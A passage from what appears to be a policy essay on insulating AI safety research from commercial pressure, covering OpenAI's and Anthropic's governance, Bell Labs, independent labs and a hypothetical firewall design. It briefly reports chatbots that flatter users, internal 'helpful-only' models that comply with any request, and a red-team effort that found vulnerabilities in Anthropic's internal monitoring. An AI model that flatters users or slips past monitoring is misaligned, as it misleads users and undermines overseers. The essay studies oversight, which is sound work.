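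California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charity above them, so a victory would not necessarily show that the 2025 conditions work. But because the state named the Foundation as a defendant, the Foundation's directors now have their own legal reason to examine the company's conduct closely.

A separate group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over its effect on users, asking about advertising, efforts to keep people engaged, and models that flatter them (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Product-harm researchers would study the same subjects.

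### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic organised itself as a public benefit corporation and added a trust in 2023. The trust has places for five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic says the arrangement is designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

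The trust's power comes from special shares, called Class T, which pay nothing but elect directors. The number they could elect rose in stages, over time and as Anthropic raised more money. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors by October 2026, but one of its seats had been empty since May. By leaving that seat vacant, the trust had lost its working majority. The board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie.

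Even with a majority, the trust acts indirectly. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would. Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a more direct say over certain risk reports, but the company can rewrite that policy.

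Shareholders could originally override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, describes a failsafe that let shareholders change the arrangement by a large majority, the size of which increased over time. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Outsiders could not check the exact terms, because loops found no such mechanism in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement was not public as of early October 2026.

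### What the prospectus changed

Under the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of directors. But the company's seven co-founders also get a single share of a new class, Class F. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders hold it through Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

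The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them. Members of the public can buy ordinary shares, but even together they cannot outvote the founders. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

The founders now appear able to overrule the trust if the employees agree, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote on certain limited matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This should give more weight to employees who have less to gain from a high share price. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, though each still held more than 240 million shares in September.

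The new structure protects Anthropic well against outside investors who want faster profits, but less well against its own executives, since the Amodeis are both founders and managers. The trust's power also loosened one of the usual checks on them. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

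The special share held by Anthropic's founders will expire once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point but thinks the trust is better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee currently consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

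Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who bought after reading this will find it harder to complain if the company delays a model.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it elects | All | A majority |
| Direct power over releases | Its safety committee can halt them | Only where company policy requires its approval |
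| Financial interest in the company | About a quarter of the shares | None |
| Who can remove its control | Its own board, after notifying California | Founders and employees together, in thezvi's reading |

### Tallarita's argument against relying on such boards

Weeks after Altman's return, the law professor Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons and a warning from the episode in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He wrote that a company that takes its social purpose seriously "must constrain the power of both investors and executives" (quoted by Board Agenda). He also expected even inventive structures to struggle against the profit motive, a tendency that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift".

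The sceptical case first assumes that investors can influence a board they have no right to elect, and the events of 2023 strongly support this. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. It had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman, but it still mattered greatly because OpenAI's staff could move there. If they had all moved, the non-profit would have kept control of a company with hardly any staff, while the same people continued their work at Microsoft without a charity overseeing them.

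A second premise is that employees who own equity will side with the business. The threat by 91% of the staff to leave shows that employees can defeat a board, but it is less clear that equity was the reason. Some may have been loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him, and a charity that paid only salaries could face the same revolt if it dismissed a popular leader.

The argument also depends on the company's constant need for new capital. The 2023 crisis is weak evidence for this, since the immediate danger was losing staff. The funding of late 2024 is better evidence, because it gave OpenAI a direct financial reason to weaken the charity's control. By March 2026 OpenAI was raising $122 billion in a single round, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

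But the attorneys general prevented OpenAI from removing the non-profit's control, and investors still provided the money. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the conversion. Investors may have thought that the Foundation would rarely use its powers, or they may have wanted a share of OpenAI whatever the terms. Either way, public officials insisted on a condition that the board might have had to give up. This fits Tallarita's final warning, reported by Board Agenda, that corporate governance can't be a long-term substitute for government regulation of catastrophic risks.

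The 2023 events tested only a board's most drastic power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. Employees who would resign over Altman's dismissal might accept a six-week delay to a launch, so the safety committee's power to halt a release could be easier to use.

### The case for trusts and charities

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended OpenAI's recapitalization as a way to ensure that safety takes priority and that charitable assets serve their purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The lawyers behind Anthropic's trust defended their design more modestly, as an experiment that would gain power gradually and that shareholders could correct if it went wrong.

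Fried and Reiter fear that these "mission guardians" may do too much if they answer to nobody, harming both the investors and the mission. They reject the assumption that guardians will always do too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

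Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's crisis in the same way. The board nearly destroyed the company, and several of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's kill switch, which should discourage trustees from acting rashly. When they wrote in May 2026, investors still seemed to control the switch.

This argument rests on very few cases, since Fried and Reiter could find only three companies with guardians of this kind. The kill switch may also make trustees hesitate when they ought to act, because they know they can be removed, and this worries sceptics like Tallarita. Passing the switch from investors to founders and employees weakens investors' influence over the trust. But Tallarita also wanted limits on executives, and the trustees now have to worry about displeasing the people they supervise.

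### Dividing OpenAI into a lab and a product company

A more radical remedy would divide OpenAI into a non-profit research body and a company that sells products. OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan would have separated the charity from the business by ending the charity's control over it. A split meant to protect research would have to give the charity the laboratory.

California's memorandum is a starting point for dividing the assets, although it provides for sharing them, which is much easier. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access, without charge, to its advanced research, intellectual property, models and employees when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

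The first difficulty would be that both organisations would want the same researchers, because those who train the next model also improve the current product. A non-profit can't offer them shares in itself, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how readily they would consider another employer. Safety testers could work more independently at the lab but would still need access to the company's unfinished products.

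Both organisations could have a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They would then need to agree on who may change the model, who may sell access to it and who is responsible if someone steals it. They would also need a rule for later versions. If only the company trained them, the lab would soon be studying outdated models. If the lab trained them and licensed them to the company, the lab would depend on the company's fees and face the payer problem again.

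Nobody can copy computing power, and the memorandum does not mention it by name. The lab could sell the Foundation's shares to pay for chips. Full ownership separation would require that sale, because a lab that kept the shares would still profit from the products. The shares might sell for $213 billion, but thezvi estimates that Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, nearly four times as much. A lab that wanted to train the largest models would therefore still need a rich customer or donor.

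After a split, the lab and the company could license patents to each other. Unpatented methods would cause more trouble, because they lose their commercial value once published. The memorandum requires that any access to research and intellectual property preserve their value. Under a similar rule, the company could object whenever the lab wanted to publish something useful to competitors.

The Foundation already has the power to begin such a split, since it appoints the company's directors and must approve any sale of the company's material assets. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company they would be voting to break up.

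## Research organisations with no products to sell

The fifth premise of the argument for separation is that an independent research organisation can find a funder and stay independent afterwards. A laboratory that broke away from OpenAI, for example, would need someone else to buy its chips. Bell Labs, one of the most productive company laboratories of the twentieth century, had unusually secure funding, but it came from a monopoly. AI organisations that set out to do research before selling anything have had to rely on donors, governments and investors.

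### How telephone callers paid for Bell Labs

Bell Labs, founded in 1925, was a separate company owned by AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, and its equipment maker, Western Electric. By 1950 it employed 6,000 people, including four future winners of the Nobel Prize in physics. Its researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell and founded information theory (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). AT&T paid for basic science because it expected discoveries to be useful somewhere in such a large group, even if nobody could predict where.

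Regulators set AT&T's telephone prices, which let the company pass the cost of research on to callers. The local telephone companies it owned contributed part of their revenue to research, with the approval of state regulators, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T* calls this an "R&D tax" on phone calls. In 1974 the tax raised more than $500 million, about 2% of AT&T's revenue. Research managers could plan 10 or 20 years ahead because most callers had no other telephone company to switch to.

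Secure funding did not guarantee that the public benefited quickly. A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T and its subsidiaries owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of them. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, adds that AT&T often delayed introducing new inventions, partly to protect its returns. The researchers had plenty of freedom, but commercial managers decided when their inventions went on sale.

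### When Bell's patents became free

In 1949 the US government sued to split Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split. A 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, left AT&T intact. In return, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked, and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

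Watzinger and colleagues measured how far the inventions spread by counting later patents that cited them. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that came out in the same year and technical field and had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954, when AT&T offered, as part of a settlement, to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. Over the first five years of free licensing, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose 17% relative to the matched patents.

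Start-ups and individual inventors gained most. They cited the patents 32% more, while large, old companies cited them about 6% more. Before the settlement, a start-up had to negotiate with AT&T, the largest private corporation in the world, and pay royalties of 1% to 6% of sales.

Innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted. AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use the inventions but could not reach most customers. An AI company that published all its research would probably also help start-ups in other fields more than competitors in markets where it controlled access to customers.

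After the settlement limited AT&T to selling telecommunications, the company also moved Bell Labs' research towards that field. The owner's markets therefore influenced the choice of projects even in a laboratory with guaranteed funding.

### Research after the 1984 break-up

A second government lawsuit broke up AT&T on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local telephone networks, while AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. Bell Labs was therefore still tied to commercial products, but it lost the income from local telephone bills that had paid for research, and AT&T's remaining businesses now had to compete.

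*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting in AT&T's technologies with patenting in similar technologies where AT&T had not been active. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year than expected from this comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). AT&T and its successors filed 24% fewer, but their number of top patents did not fall. Patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches. The new regional companies could buy equipment from any supplier, and the share that they and AT&T bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

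The National Academies were much more pessimistic about long-term research. After 1984, industry support for fundamental telecommunications research declined and became less stable, and federal funding did not make up the difference. Competing telephone companies left most research to equipment makers, which increasingly pursued short-term goals. IEEE ComSoc's *After Bell Labs* lists Bellcore, the laboratory that the regional companies shared, among the research houses that have vanished.

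Both accounts can be right, because a break-up that helped competition could still have harmed exploratory research. Watzinger and Schnitzer's main estimate covers patents filed up to 1990, and a laboratory can keep patenting the results of earlier science for years after it stops taking on new projects. A larger number of companies may also produce more inventions even if none of them funds work that takes 20 years.

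*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found a similar decline well beyond telecommunications. Between 1980 and 2006, scientists at large companies in a range of industries published less. The value companies appeared to get from scientific research fell while the value of their patents held steady. The decline was associated with globalisation and with companies operating in fewer lines of business. Science had not become less useful for making products. A company with fewer businesses has fewer places to use an unexpected discovery, so AT&T's original reason for funding basic science no longer applies to it.

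AI companies have partly reversed this decline by hiring thousands of scientists. But none of them has anything like a regulated levy on captive customers, so if sales fall, they can't ask a regulator to let them charge more for research.

### Donors and governments as funders

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted it to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". LawZero had about 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, two organisations concerned about AI risk (Fortune, 2025).

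LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system differs from the agents that AI companies sell, so a commercial laboratory might not give it many chips. LawZero also expects Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for existing frontier models. It could estimate the probability that a model's next action would cause harm, so that a company could block the action. But AI companies would have to adopt the guardrail, and LawZero, as a separately owned organisation, has no power to make them do so.

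In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to CAN$300 million for the project, about three months before its first $30 million was due to run out. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. The sum is ten times what an ordinary safety charity might hope for, but it would last less than three weeks at the rate Anthropic spent on computing for research and development in 2025.

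LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from both government and market pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Canadian and German governments now provide most of its known funding. Canada's AI minister said the investment would help develop AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart spoke of technological sovereignty. Neither government is known to have interfered with the research, but ministers who want a national AI industry may eventually prefer a useful model to a cautious one, and a change of government could end the funding.

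The Allen Institute for AI shows how a change of funder can redirect research. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the non-profit in 2014. Allen's company and later his estate funded it, but its main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation created under his instructions. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the foundation prefers applied AI to expensive work on frontier models. It is also replacing annual funding with a system that requires researchers to submit proposals.

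Microsoft has hired the institute's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and two leading researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi led work on OLMo, a language model the institute releases openly, and on a $152 million project with the chipmaker Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. All three joined Microsoft AI, the division that later absorbed AI Frontiers, and kept their university posts. The Decoder links their departure partly to the change in funding.

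The foundation may well be right that applied AI does more good per dollar. Spending 4% of its assets each year would give it about $124 million for everything it supports, which would pay for little frontier model training. But even without a sales department, the institute's researchers lost support for long-term work because the people who controlled the money wanted something more practical.

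### Investors who are prepared to wait

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company aimed to build one product, a safe AI more capable than people, without frequent interim releases. It promised to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that the company published no research in its first two years.

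Globes reports in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that the company has raised $7 billion and that Nvidia invested about $5 billion. In July 2026 the company said that the new money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever has shown that a famous scientist can fund frontier research for at least two years without revenue.

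But investors who value Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion expect it to earn money eventually. Globes reported in August that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and one investor said a first model was imminent. Nvidia also sells the chips that the company will use, so it profits as the research grows, whatever it finds. Before investing, Nvidia received rare access to work that the company keeps secret from the public, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026).

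Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that wants to automate scientific experiments. By December it had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. This sum is about five times LawZero's known funding since 2025. Dean has said that the founders may put society's interests ahead of the company's finances, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*. In September the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of $50 billion, and anyone who invests at that price will want a say in how often the founders put society's interests first.

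Discovery Loop has no product yet and plans to be its own first customer, using its AI agents to speed up its research, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). It is already sharing early results with a few companies. Its founders have left Google, but The Indian Express reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor and that Google's cloud division supplies the company's computing power.

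| Organisation | Main funders | Known funding | Computing and models | Change or pressure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Donors, then Canada and Germany | About $30 million, then up to CAN$300 million | Its own computing centre planned in Canada | Ministers want national control of AI |
| Allen Institute for AI | Paul Allen and his estate, then a foundation | Grants from a $3.1 billion foundation | Builds its own open models | Funder prefers applied work, leading researchers have left |
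| Safe Superintelligence | Investors, including Nvidia and Alphabet | $7 billion | Trains its own models on Google and Nvidia chips | Some investors reportedly want a product |
| Discovery Loop | Investors, including Alphabet | $1.2 billion | Google's cloud | Already sharing results with companies |

Investors have provided far more money than donors or governments, but they expect a return. Another weakness of using start-ups to replace Bell Labs, according to Noahpinion's *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, is that their funding can dry up when share prices fall. Both newer companies raised their money while investors were unusually keen on AI. OpenAI also began as a research laboratory with no products, and within four years the cost of its models had pushed it to create a for-profit subsidiary.

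### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to quit the frontier companies. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. He said their chief executives may see the danger, but shareholders, profits and rivals limit what they do about it. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

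Bengio rejected two common reasons for staying in the AI race, that China must not win it and that only one's own company can be trusted with the technology. He told those who feel the race will happen anyway that each of them has a choice. He wrote that LawZero and similar organisations answer to no shareholders but lack time and people, and that LawZero had a plan to raise billions more.

He also conceded that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public for doing good. This matters most for safety testing, because someone who tests unreleased models would lose access to them on leaving, while a theorist can continue the same work at LawZero. Anthropic has agreed to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which could reduce this loss, but only for the few people who get it.

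Bengio's appeal also leaves open who would replace those who go. If one worried tester resigns, the company can hire someone less worried, and its executives will hear fewer objections. Safety researchers might gain more influence by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to force the board to take Sam Altman back, if the company could not easily replace them. But staying does not guarantee influence either, since a company can dismiss researchers, as OpenAI did with three that October.

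Bengio has a conflict of interest, in the sense used by the National Academies, because he runs an organisation that wants to hire the people he is addressing. That is not evidence of insincerity, and he has warned about the dangers of AI since well before he founded LawZero. A more practical question for a researcher deciding whether to leave is whether their project needs the company's models.

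### What a public laboratory would cost

Some proposals would have governments pay for frontier research directly. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost and publish the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that a European equivalent for AI would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, which is several times CERN's annual budget each year.

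Shared funding would make it harder for any one government to control the research. It might also lead to more disputes than at CERN, because a powerful AI model, unlike most newly discovered particles, has immediate commercial and military uses. The members would have to agree on who could use the model and which results were too dangerous to publish.

The United States already has national laboratories that combine secret and open research. The Department of Energy AI Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2024, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years to expand their work on AI. That annual sum is less than 60% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing for research and development in 2025. A national laboratory would also depend on Congress for its yearly budget and could face pressure to put military work first. A government can have its own stake in how research is organised,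 as the Defense Department did when it campaigned against breaking up AT&T.

An endowment offers more lasting protection. A donor gives an institute a large sum once, with no right to take it back or choose its directors, and the institute funds its work from the investment income. If it spends 4% of the endowment a year, it needs $25 for every dollar of annual budget. LawZero's first budget of roughly $20 million a year would require about $500 million, which a single rich donor could provide. Matching Anthropic's 2025 spending on research computing would require more than $100 billion.

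The institute would have to own the endowment itself. The Allen Institute depends on a separate foundation, which can change its priorities and ask researchers to apply again. An endowment in AI company shares would create a different problem, because the institute would grow richer whenever the company it studied did well.

These costs suggest that full separation is much easier to sustain for some kinds of research than for others. A modest endowment could support theoretical work. It could also support much of the research on product harms if the law guaranteed access to usage logs. Training frontier models outside a company requires a government or investors willing to spend billions of dollars a year, and either will want something in return.

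### Research status as a shield

A separate research organisation can also serve the commercial interests it appears to be independent of. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Companies may also copy works for analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right. A company would therefore benefit if a research organisation did its copying.

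The directive tries to prevent this. A research organisation must have research, or teaching that includes research, as its primary goal. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results. DeepMind would find this last condition very hard to meet, because Google's parent owns it and its research goes into Google's products.

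The main test so far involves LAION, a German non-profit that published links to billions of online images, with captions. Developers used its collections to train image generators, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION. It held that building the collection counted as scientific research because LAION gave it away free, even though companies also used it. The court also found that Kneschke had not shown that any company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to its work. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

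Baio (2022), in *AI Data Laundering*, had already argued that such arrangements let companies avoid responsibility. Stability AI helped to fund LAION's work, then built a commercial product on the results. Baio's other examples included video clips that academics gathered from a stock-footage site and Meta used to train a video generator. In each case, researchers collected material under the looser rules or expectations that apply to research, and a company benefited.

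The charge is only partly convincing in LAION's case. LAION published links to images, so a company that wanted to train a model still had to download them and find its own legal basis for doing so. Students and small companies could use the collection too. But whoever has the most chips benefits most from equal access, and the directive's test does not take that into account. A company can fund a non-profit, wait for it to publish and make more use of the results than anyone else, all without preferential access.

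## Can research and product be pulled apart in AI?

LAION could work apart from the companies that used its images because a published list of links needs little further work. A frontier model, by contrast, keeps changing while people pay to use it. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centres, has said that the company's models are now essentially in constant training, whereas OpenAI used to stop at a certain point. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*. Inference means running a model to answer requests. His remark counts against the sixth premise of the argument for separation, that research can be separated from the product without getting worse.

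### What ties research to the product

Researchers and customers often use the same model. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding product, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases (cited in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Researchers at a separate laboratory would have to rent that tool or build their own.

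The work has also become harder to classify, because each gain from scaling up language models is both a research result and a product improvement. A person familiar with OpenAI's research told The Irish Times that the company treats language models as an engineering problem and makes big gains by scaling up computing power, algorithms and data.

Research and product teams draw on the same pool of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Computing power for research still grew, because OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025. Anthropic schedules training around hours of peak demand to save money, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A laboratory without customers could not share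 chips in this way.

Customers also supply data and reveal faults, which is why Mark Chen argues that real-world use speeds up OpenAI's research. Researchers who study the harm products cause depend on customers most. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes how someone prone to delusions may lose touch with reality over weeks of talking to a chatbot that confirms their beliefs. The user reads one exchange at a time and can't easily see the change, but the company can find it in the combined records of many users.

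### Models at work before anyone buys them

Firewalls most easily miss a company's own use of its new models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff whose work they could automate. They also warned that companies might cut back outside sales to keep this advantage, and might never sell some systems.

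Charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mark when staff got access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview separately from when it was released. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with this model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

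The internal version of a model may be more dangerous than the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use internal "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Companies may also let internal models change experimental code or start training runs. Testing the customers' version reveals little about those risks. Commercial pressure affects internal use too, because a model that speeds up research lets the company release its next product sooner.

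Laws have a similar gap. According to Kwon and Casper, California's and New York's laws covered internal use as of January 2026 but left key terms such as "extensively" undefined. European law also appeared to cover internal use, except for systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A bill in the US Congress would have let regulators enforce its rules only after a company released a system to outsiders.

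A firewall also needs a definition of internal use. Stix and colleagues count only models that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy it. The second definition suits a firewall better, because a model sold to the public can still damage its successor if it has access to the training code.

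### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange draws on the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must use their discretion in someone else's interest. He argues that a company owes similar loyalty to people who use its AI assistant for months, because it designs the assistant to invite their reliance and can change it at will. Deciding under a conflict of interest breaches this duty even if nobody is harmed, as when a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from and the venture succeeds.

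Lange ranks the remedies for a conflict of interest. A company must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't influence anyone's judgement, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. Firewalls are a way to neutralise a conflict. Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for user engagement from those that design the training, along with independent review and records of the reasons for each decision. None of these measures removes the company's interest in keeping people talking.

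Lange doubts that such measures are currently enough for AI assistants. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one without changing the other. A commercial AI company often trains its assistant to raise the same usage figures that bring in revenue, and engineers struggle to separate the training target from the commercial one. Moving the staff who watch those figures to another building would not change what the assistant is trained to do. Lange concludes that if engineers can't separate the two targets, the company must stop training on figures tied to retention or revenue.

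Advertising would make the problem worse. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as it explored adverts in ChatGPT, and warned that they could create incentives to shape users' behaviour in ways "we don't have the tools to understand".

Lange's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure how closely any company links revenue and training. He also accepts that training on people's ratings produces flattering models whatever the company's source of revenue, so removing the commercial interest would not remove the flattery. His objection applies mainly to the people who set training targets. A tester who only measures how often a model flatters users can work behind a firewall, because the company can separate her pay and career from the usage figures.

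### What a company can still separate

People can work on the same object without sharing authority over it, as they do in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. Computing power can also be divided. OpenAI can already report how many chips each class of model uses in a given week, so it could reserve some chips for a separate unit.

Another reply is that much safety research doesn't need the newest model. Researchers can develop theory, study older models or negotiate temporary access to a new one. Those who need access to a company's systems don't always have to work there. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

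An Anthropic experiment shows the limits of this reply. The company asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weaker model's performance and what the stronger model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Outsiders could afford many such experiments, but someone with access to the largest models would still have to test whether the methods work on them.

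### A firewall for a company of 3,000

Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, has 3,000 staff and 100,000 chips, with half the chips used for research and training and half for serving customers. It creates an assurance unit of 300 people: 180 safety testers (including Noor), 70 product-harm researchers and 50 support staff (including the unit's own lawyers).

Another 200 safety engineers stay with the training teams, because they need to influence models during development. Alder's 150 exploratory researchers also stay outside the barrier, but Alder guarantees them 5% of its chips for three years. The other 2,350 people train, build, sell and run the products.

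The assurance unit works under seven further rules:

- **Computing power.** It gets 5% of all Alder's chips, or 5,000. The share covers every chip because Alder could shrink a share of "research" chips by relabelling training as product work.
- **Pay.** Staff receive fixed salaries and hold no Alder shares.
- **Hiring and dismissal.** A committee of outside directors appoints the unit's head and must approve any dismissal, redundancy or forced transfer.
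- **Access to weights.** The unit takes its own copy of each model, including helpful-only versions, before anyone uses the model for privileged work. Its product-harm researchers can also study usage logs without users' names.
- **Contact.** Noor can talk to engineers at any time if she logs the conversation. Product managers can discuss unfinished findings only with a witness from the unit. Anyone can pass on an urgent warning immediately and record it afterwards.
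- **Publication.** The unit can publish a finding 60 days after giving it to Alder. The outside directors can withhold details that would help attackers, but they can't withhold the conclusion.
- **Release.** The unit's head can stop a release, or privileged internal use, if a model exceeds a limit set in advance. Only the outside directors can overrule this, and they must give written reasons.

| Rule | Precedent and result | Main cost | Easiest way round |
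|---|---|---|---|
| Separate unit | Boeing's reforms reduced interference, but some engineers kept their old supervisors | Testers learn of design changes later | Call a test "quality control" and leave it with the product team |
| 5% of chips | OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never received its promised 20% | 5,000 chips that serve no customers | Supply old chips, or only quiet hours |
| Fixed pay, no shares | Bank analysts' bias fell by up to 81%, under a wider set of reforms | $90 million a year, if shares are worth $300,000 a year per person | Hint at a well-paid product job later |
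| Directors approve dismissals | Banks needed the regulator's consent to dismiss monitors, with no separate test | Alder is slower to remove poor performers | Give an unwelcome tester dull work |
| Own copy of each model | METR's access at Anthropic is too recent to judge | More people could leak a model | Change the model after the unit copies it |
| Logged contact | Banks used chaperones, with no separate test | Slower, more guarded conversations | Talk in the corridor |
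| Right to publish | Gujarat's auditors reported to the regulator, but became honest only after wider reforms | Lawsuits, and clues for rivals | Call the whole finding a security secret |
| Power to stop | No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has sunk at sea | Weeks of delay while rivals launch | Set the limit too high in advance |

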